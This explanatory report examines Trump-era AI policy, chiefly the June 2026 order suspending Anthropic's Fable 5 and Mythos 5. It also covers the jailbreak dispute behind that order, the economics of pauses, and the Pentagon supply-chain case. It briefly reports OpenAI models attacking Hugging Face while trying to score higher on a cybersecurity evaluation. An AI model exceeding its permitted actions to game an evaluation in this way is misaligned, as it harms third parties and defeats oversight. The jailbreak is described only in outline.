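The December 3 deadlines fit it too. By December 31 each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. But the commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

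### Was it chance?

If Trump's AI policy were random, knowing what had just happened would not help anyone guess whether the next move would tighten control or loosen it. Tightening and loosening would also be mixed together over time. They were not. Leaving out the chip decisions and the task force, the table contains thirteen moves. Seven loosened control or were meant to, and those seven include all five from 2025. If someone shuffled the thirteen moves into a random order, the chance that the first five would all be loosening is

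C(7, 5) / C(13, 5) = 21 / 1,287,

or about 1 in 61. Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*.

This is a rough check. Another person might list different moves, and some of these depend on each other, since the December deadlines carry out the September Accord. The check also can't rule out a president who picks a direction at random and then keeps to it for a year. But it is evidence against the simplest picture, in which Trump might ban or subsidize AI on any given day.

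Chance explains the timing of single decisions better than their direction. If Sacks had not called on May 21, Trump might well have signed the order that afternoon. But this very erratic episode had modest consequences, because Trump signed a similar order twelve days later, with a shorter testing period.

### Did events drive it?

If the administration was responding to evidence, it should have tightened control after models showed dangerous abilities, and responded more strongly to greater dangers, whichever company built the model. The timing fits the first prediction well. Officials who had dismissed AI safety for a year began discussing government review soon after Mythos Preview appeared. No comparable model had appeared in 2025, and they did not tighten control over models that year.

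This explanation fits the size of the responses much less well. Officials held back the wider release of Mythos Preview because of what criminals might do with it. OpenAI's own models actually attacked Hugging Face, which is much closer to the loss of control that alignment researchers fear. Yet two months later Trump was denouncing a conspiracy against AI, and the main general response was a voluntary accord. GPT-5.5 also doesn't fit, because a government reacting only to hacking ability would have examined it about as closely as Mythos Preview.

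Public opinion may explain some of the difference. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing development would be good. The Accord came nine days after the poll ended and gave Trump something to show voters before the November 3 midterms without limiting what companies could build. But policy that followed opinion alone would have been stricter. A Future of Life Institute poll in May found that 87 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security, yet Trump signed an order that disclaimed that power.

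### Did advisers and companies decide it?

If people compete for the president's attention, policy should change when different people gain access to him, companies should be treated unequally, and orders should come out as compromises. Much of the record fits this pattern. The plan for government testing took shape in the weeks after Sacks left his post, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos Preview. Sacks then stopped the order by phone, and the version Trump signed gave something to both sides. The administration decided to let H20 sales resume after Huang lobbied for it.

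The task force may prolong the contest. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, worry that rules would slow development or reduce competition. Michael is on the task force, and Wiles is one of the two people it reports to. A group divided this way would probably produce something like voluntary commitments with dates attached.

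Campaign money is a weaker explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. That donation, along with Anthropic's contract fight with the Pentagon, might help explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got less scrutiny than Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But in May Trump canceled the testing order that OpenAI supported. And if the donation had bought protection, OpenAI could presumably have avoided the government's request in June to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

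Access to Trump can too easily explain almost any policy in hindsight, because whatever he decides, someone will have recently asked him for it. The explanation is most convincing where reporters knew about a call before they knew what the final order would contain, as in May. It is least convincing for the Accord, which nearly every faction could accept.

Events and access to the president together explain the record better than either does alone. New hacking abilities and hacking incidents brought AI risk to his attention, and the people around him then determined how much he did about it. This explanation doesn't require him to act at random, though their influence makes it hard for outsiders to know which faction will win.

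### What Ball and Askonas expected

If the policy was mostly unpredictable, well-informed observers should have forecast it badly. In December 2024, Jon Askonas, a political scientist with ties to Republicans in Washington, discussed the coming administration with Ball and the journalist Timothy Lee, who published the conversation in *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*.

Askonas expected officials to care most about China, then censorship, then the economy, and considerably less about catastrophic risk. The order on "woke" AI and the constant talk of beating China fit that ranking. Even in 2026, officials responded to cybersecurity concerns, not to the possibility that a model might pursue goals of its own. About 17 months before Sacks made his call, Askonas also said that the technology industry's influence would depend partly on "who has the ear of the president".

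Askonas was mostly wrong about chips. Like most commentators, he expected the controls on China to advance, and this looked right for only three months in 2025. Ball, who looked right after that, had been more doubtful. He recalled Trump's remark about preferring tariffs and thought people were unprepared for how far Trump might depart from the Washington consensus.

Ball's broader hopes have a mixed record. In Hyperdimensional, he suggested that Republicans could hire good technical people and build mature partnerships with frontier companies. CAISI did reach testing agreements with more companies, but it also lost two directors within months. Ball also thought that Trump's closeness to Musk meant he had almost certainly heard good arguments for taking major AI risks seriously. In May 2026 Musk used his access to Trump to argue against a voluntary testing order, although he supported a slower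 pace of development four months later. Ball was not making a prediction, so these events do not refute him, but they suggest that having a worried adviser near the president helps less than one might expect when the adviser also owns an AI company.

Askonas's best forecast was that some event might awaken fears of an AI apocalypse and change the politics "quite quickly". He had in mind an industrial accident or a chatbot's effect on a child, but the first such event was the arrival of a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release widely. He also thought that these fears existed across American politics, not just on the right. If so, a conventional president would have faced similar pressure in 2026.

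### Would another president have done less?

The variance argument holds only if Trump is more likely than a conventional president to restrict AI, but most of his restrictions resemble steps Biden had already taken. Platformer observed in May that companies were again submitting models for review much as they had under Biden. The Accord is much like the voluntary commitments of 2023, but it adds outside auditors, which is an improvement if they are independent and get enough access. Trump has not, however, replaced the reporting requirement in Biden's order.

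Harris would probably have kept the reporting rule and the testing institute through 2025, so she would have had more information when Mythos Preview appeared. Nobody can say whether she would have used that information to hold a model back. Her administration might have negotiated with Anthropic for months, or Congress might have attacked any restriction as Democratic overreach, the way Republicans had attacked Biden's order. Trump had less reason to fear that criticism from his own party, where Bannon and others were asking him to go further.

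The administration's restriction of the two Anthropic models on June 12 is the strongest candidate for an action a conventional president would not have taken. It was the only action in the two years that took a released frontier model away from its users, and it came ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of new models.

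## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released them. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of vetted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that checked for dangerous requests and sent them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

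In the weeks before Fable 5's public launch, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company had warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

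### From a warning to a shutdown

On June 10, the day after the release, Amodei published an essay asking for much stricter government oversight. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he wanted "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could bring on the other three sooner. He thought the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. But as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, he also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

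By then, or soon after, researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and supplies it with computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. Officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, but Amodei resisted. The government acted within 24 hours of Amazon's complaint, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank.

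Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. It required a license before the company could provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The letter did not explain what the danger was. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to an unnamed source and a New York Times report that NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused* summarizes. Anthropic's statement gives the time of the letter but no deadline.

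Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening. The company says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online, and some users kept access to Mythos Preview, the version from the spring. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) lists the security company Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco among the early testers who kept access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access.

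### How a rule about foreigners became a general ban

US export law treats some conversations inside the country as exports. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its office, the law counts this as sending the technology to Canada, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule exempts US citizens and permanent residents (green card holders) but covers everyone else, including people in the US on work visas.

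Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it could obey only by cutting everyone off. Asking customers for their passports would not have been enough, because many companies had built Claude into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned these companies that a deemed export could occur whenever a foreign employee used such a tool, even indirectly.

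The administration may have intended a general ban from the start. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it for everyone. Transformer quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps in a few weeks. This supports the argument, because keeping out only foreigners would not have given the government that time if American criminals could still use the model.

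Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for that worry. But the firm found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner, whatever they wanted the models for.

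Critics mostly questioned whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

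The department could answer that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak, because the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs even though programmers can sometimes work backward from them to the source code.

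The law fits model weights better, since whoever has them can run the model. Customers never receive the weights, but some employees do. The government's legal case was therefore probably strongest for cutting off Anthropic's own foreign researchers and weakest for cutting off the public, whose access was the reason for the order. A Biden administration rule would have put the weights of advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

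Some lawyers were more sympathetic. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal framework "facially plausible" and suggested that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* found the government's case persuasive, because officials who fear a leak can sensibly stop it before arguing about the technical details. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

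### Whether Anthropic's own researchers lost the models

The order explicitly covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers, so it could slow work on the successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in addition to limiting the use of those models. Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, gave these employees back Mythos 5, according to a passage quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). That passage would have been unnecessary if they had kept their access, and Anthropic said it was complying with the order, so its foreign staff without green cards almost certainly lost both models for two weeks.

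| Period | Public | Approved organizations | Anthropic's foreign staff without green cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Both models |
| June 12 to 26 | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| June 26 to 30 | Neither | Mythos 5, for more than 100 US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 |
| From July 1 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, with wider access under discussion | Both models |

The number of people affected is less clear. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading AI companies are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban like this locks most of a company's engineers out of its own best models. That probably overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers have become citizens or hold green cards. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, was born abroad but has a green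 card, so the order did not apply to him. According to IBTimes UK, it did apply to Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company. Anthropic would not discuss individual employees.

Arel (2026), in *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, reports seeing estimates that 30 to 70 percent of Anthropic's staff were foreign. Arel also reports that employees informally said Mythos sped up the company's research by a factor of about four, while the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated 1.55. Arel called the post "shower thoughts" and had little confidence in it as a whole, but the figures give a rough idea of the delay.

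If 30 percent of researchers lost a tool that had made them 1.55 times as fast, research output would fall by 0.3 × (1 − 1/1.55), or about 11 percent. Over two weeks, the company would lose about a day and a half of work. If 70 percent lost a tool that had made them four times as fast, output would fall by 0.7 × (1 − 1/4), or about 53 percent, and the company would lose about a week. The real loss was probably smaller than these estimates, because everyone could still use Opus 4.8.

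Arel believed that Anthropic had also cut off its American staff, which would raise the figures. The order did not require this, and the company's statements mention only customers and users. The order also did not stop Anthropic from training other models. It therefore slowed development slightly at one company, mainly by taking a research tool away from some of its staff.

### What the two sides still dispute

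Anthropic and the administration describe the jailbreak very differently. Sacks, who was still advising Trump, gave the administration's version on June 13. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, that this allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Amodei had refused to fix it. In his account, officials reluctantly used export controls against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

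Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On June 30, the company acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which it had not mentioned on June 12. That code may be what Sacks meant by a cyber weapon. But Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same code, including a much weaker Claude model and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

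The company ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in that result, but some outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's paper and told the Wall Street Journal "it's not a jailbreak". More than 150 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking officials to lift the restrictions. If a Chinese model could do the same work, taking Fable 5 away from foreigners would not have kept that ability from them. The government could still argue that one successful trick made others more likely, and that waiting for a universal jailbreak would be reckless.

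Nobody outside the government knows what analysis it did before sending the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says CAISI has tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. Anthropic doesn't say when CAISI reached that view, but if CAISI already held it on June 12, its findings would be a strange basis for the order.

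The administration may also have had a reason it did not give Anthropic. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The report relies on one unnamed source, who did not identify the group or say how it got in. Anthropic said officials had not raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak. Suspected Chinese access would explain the urgency better than Amazon's paper does, and would also explain why the government used export controls.

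Many people suspected the order was retaliation. One Anthropic employee asked colleagues, "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?" In early March, during the dispute over military use of Claude, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from certain federal work. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

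Sacks denied any connection and said the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be odd if it wanted to ruin the company. Retaliation also can't explain why Amazon, which had about $13 billion committed to Anthropic, raised the alarm. But hostility may have affected how officials responded. If the two sides had trusted each other, officials might have given Anthropic a week to fix the problem, and Anthropic might have agreed to withdraw the model for a few days.

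Trump's role is also unclear. Lutnick signed the letter, and reports on how it came about describe the roles of Jassy, Bessent and Sacks in much more detail than the president's. The variance argument relies on the president's own discretion, but here subordinates may have done most of the deciding.

### Terms of release

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei mostly stayed out of the negotiations, which reduced friction. Tom Brown, another Anthropic founder, met with Lutnick and other officials. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize Amazon's technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

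Lutnick's letter of June 26 allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

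In return, Anthropic promised not only to repair the safeguard but also to give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff to help test them. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks to the government quickly and to provide computing power for government research. Much of this extends work the company had been doing with officials for almost two years.

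Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score four things:

- how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

Amazon's technique would score very low on the first, according to Anthropic's tests. A shared scale might have settled that part of the argument before June 12 if the government had accepted Anthropic's measurements or made its own.

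### The request to OpenAI

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 with a launch limited at the government's request. It had shown officials the model beforehand and expected to widen access in the coming weeks. OpenAI said it had told the government who its first partners were, while Wingrove and Metz report that the government approved them. If officials could reject a partner, they had something close to a veto over the launch.

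OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. According to Axios, it also said that such government reviews were not sustainable. No OpenAI customer lost a model they were already using, and Lutnick did not have to send a letter. But OpenAI had just seen what happened when Anthropic refused a similar request, so its agreement was not entirely voluntary.

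The request weakens the theory that the administration was only punishing Anthropic, since OpenAI was on much better terms with it. It also suggests that officials had begun to treat advanced hacking ability as a reason to delay any company's model. Still, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on the market throughout, even though it could apparently do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do.

### What people made of it

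Hardly anyone defended the procedure. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer argued that the administration had created the worst kind of licensing system, with no formal tests and no threshold for what is too dangerous. The order gave the government roughly the power Amodei had proposed two days earlier, but without the outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions that he had also asked for.

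Just Security traced the improvisation to Trump's cancellation of Biden's reporting rule in January 2025. It also pointed to a national security memorandum that the administration released a week before the shutdown to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the US military relied on. The government then made Anthropic disable Mythos for allied governments that were using it to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

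Members of Congress from both parties raised similar concerns at the July hearing. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security.

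Graylin and Rosenwasser thought the worst damage was to foreign customers' trust in American AI. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and advertised it as free of borders. A Japanese company promoted its own model as having no risk of export controls. Both companies must have started building their models before the order, but they could use the order to market them. Ball said it made no sense for the administration to sell advanced chips to China while banning Britain from using the best American models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Ball called the order "cartoonish".

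Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The company had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely, and Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. The criticism has some force, but a company that expects its warnings to lead to such an order has a reason to keep quiet about what its next model can do.

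A few people welcomed the precedent. Ball speculated that people worried about extinction, perhaps including some Anthropic employees, might be pleased because the order could slow AI down. On LessWrong, a commenter in *philipreal's Shortform* was annoyed at losing Fable 5 but said the order "lowered my P(doom)" (their estimate of the chance of catastrophe). The commenter thought officials had learned that simple safeguards can't contain a model's abilities, and had shown they could ban a model at a time when every other federal measure was voluntary.

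Kessler's testimony gives that view some support. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Those tools would not stop a company from training a more dangerous model and keeping it to itself, although the company might have to do so without its foreign staff.

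## Would an arbitrary restriction lower the risk?

A government can restrict AI without making it safer. The June 2026 order took two models away from Anthropic's users but left the company free to train their successors. The variance argument works only if a restriction makes a catastrophe less likely. Whether a sudden restriction would do that depends mostly on what it stops and how people use the delay.

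### What each kind of restriction stops

| What the government restricts | Who or what it holds up | Probable effect on when more dangerous models arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Use, for example by foreigners or by one agency | Some customers | Almost none |
| Release | All customers, and the company's revenue | Small at first, larger if the company can then afford fewer chips |
| Training | The next model | A delay, but much shorter than the ban if other research continues |
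| Chips | Training, research and service to customers | A delay that depends on whether companies can get chips elsewhere |
| Research, for example by limiting how new models help build the next ones | AI's contribution to its own development | Possibly the longest delay, if the rule stays in force |

Restrictions on use and release can still prevent a disaster caused by criminals by keeping the model out of their reach. These restrictions do much less to prevent loss of control, which can happen inside the company developing the model. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A ban on releasing them would not have prevented the attack.

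A release ban could speed up research for a while, because a company that can't serve customers has spare computing power. But it also costs the company revenue that it would have spent on chips, and it gives Chinese developers less to distill. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would instead require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Raising the customers' share to 100 percent would amount to a pause.

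annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, distinguishes between blocking a model's release, its use inside the company and the training of the next version. The post favors blocking internal use. It argues that if regulators delayed training instead, better methods would accumulate in the meantime, and developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

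### How much time a pause buys

Anthropic provided a test case in November 2026, when it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. Anthropic kept selling its current models.

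In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

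The estimate is so low because Anthropic did not stop its other research. While the big training run is on hold, staff can still test ideas on smaller models, improve their training methods and use existing models in their research. The run starts late but with better methods, so the company makes up most of the lost time. A six-week delay could still be expensive for Anthropic, because customers who want the best model today may buy a competitor's.

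Competitors also limit what a restriction on one company can achieve. Suppose the leading company is *L* months ahead of the next one, and a ban sets it back by *d* months. If the second company carries on as before, the first dangerous model arrives later by *d* or *L* months, whichever is smaller. A ban on a company that isn't in the lead doesn't change the date. American companies are a few months apart, so even a permanent ban on the leader would delay that model by only a few months.

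The June order lasted 18 days. If it had stopped Anthropic's pretraining for that long, it would have delayed dangerous capabilities by about a day, assuming Lifland's estimate scales in proportion to the length of the pause.

In one example, the AI Futures Project supposes that AI has a 75 percent chance of irreversibly taking over if development goes at full speed, and about a 40 percent chance if outside assessors hold American companies back while the US stays ahead of China. The group thinks the US could slow down alone for about a year. As a rough estimate, if each day of that year contributed equally, one day would lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, and 2 or 3 days would lower it by 0.2 or 0.3. A sudden ban would probably lower it by less, because the assessors in the example also make companies take precautions.

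Restrictions on research look more promising in the same model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new AI model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate when superintelligence will arrive. The table compares its estimates with Lifland's.

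| Restriction | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Waiting periods have a larger effect than a single late training run because they apply to every new model, and each late model also slows work on the next. But they gain only months, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that this is much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

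A president acting on impulse would find a waiting period hard to impose, because somebody has to define what counts as AI research and auditors need to see how companies use their models internally. But the AI Futures Project thinks the government could order a simple pause of the whole industry with almost no preparation. Such a pause is the best case for the variance argument because it would stop training at every American company at once. The government's legal authority to order it is much less certain than its practical ability to do so.

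### Using the time

People who want a slowdown disagree about how long it has to be. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would require a deal with China. The mathematician Olle Häggström has compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers per hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he judges that Anthropic's 14-day wait slows the car to about 85, when the driver needs to stop. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

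Amodei used to be skeptical of pauses because he didn't know what people would do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that studying alignment on 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers can learn much more from them. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

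The 2-to-3-day estimate therefore doesn't capture the full effect of Anthropic's decision. If the extra staff fix a flaw in how the company aligns its next model, the risk falls even if that model is released on nearly the same date. A government ban could have the same benefit if it came with similar work. But during the June shutdown, Anthropic had to focus on blocking one jailbreak and getting its models back online, which probably taught it little about alignment.

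### Catching up afterwards

A common objection to pauses is that progress speeds up once they end. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. If progress resumes at its old rate, a 42-day pause delays all later progress by 42 days. If companies catch up completely, there is no lasting delay. The actual effect is somewhere in between, and Lifland estimates that only about 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's six weeks will become lasting delay. A pause that also stopped research and chip purchases would presumably delay progress more.

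Catching up after a pause could also be dangerous. If computing power and new methods accumulate during the pause, the next model may be far more capable than the last, and people will have had no chance to study anything in between. Supporters of a pause reply that it should continue until researchers know how to make the next step safely, and that the government can lift it gradually. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests limits that rise over time at an adjustable rate. It also warns that pausing too early and then resuming may add no time, or even take time away, in the period when extra time matters most.

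The reply works for a planned pause but not for a brief, unexpected one. Companies that expect a ban to end soon have a strong reason to prepare for its end, for example by generating training data they can use later. The timing would also depend on luck. IFP, a think tank, proposes setting thresholds in advance, so that companies would have an incentive to shift resources away from automated AI research only once it posed severe risks. The AI Futures Project sees some value in starting early anyway, because a first pause would set a precedent and give officials practice.

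### Whether less careful developers gain

The other standard objection is that a pause gives the lead to whoever ignores it. On China, the AI Futures Project answers that Chinese companies depend heavily on American models and methods, so an American halt would slow them too. It estimates the American lead at roughly 4 to 8 months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped. The US could start again if China came too close. Better security might lengthen the lead, because a foreign government could probably now steal a new model soon after an American company built it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Washington has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter chip controls.

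These are good answers to someone who opposes slowing the whole American industry. They do little to justify a ban on one company, because its competitors are only a few months behind, have plenty of chips and can hire the staff it loses. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic thinks a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could show that they had slowed down. So if a president restricts the most careful company, the risk could rise even though that company's models are delayed.

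### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic has a better claim than most companies to be a careful developer, and in 2026 the Trump administration took drastic action against it twice. The first time was in March, over military use of Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a court opinion:

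- **January:** Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- **February 24:** He met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms.
- **February 26:** Anthropic refused.
- **March 3:** Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk in the department's systems.
- **March 6:** The department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

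Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government cited national security in refusing any restrictions on its use of the model. Officials can reasonably argue that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out, but they could have acted on that argument by buying another company's model. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that the department invoked a rarely used security law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made the same point in court in May.

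Anthropic had to challenge Hegseth's two designations in separate courts because he had made them under different laws, according to the company's appeal brief. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one on March 26. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let the other stand while the case continued. The court expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm but did not want to make the government keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026)).

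The later rulings conflicted too. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The judge did not believe officials feared that Anthropic would sabotage its own software. Right after the designation, officials kept pursuing a contract with the company, and they were still discussing how to use Mythos for sensitive work. They had also considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

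On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation over Judge Karen Henderson's dissent. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for considering Claude a security risk. Because the cases involve different laws, the government could lose in California and still exclude Claude from its systems.

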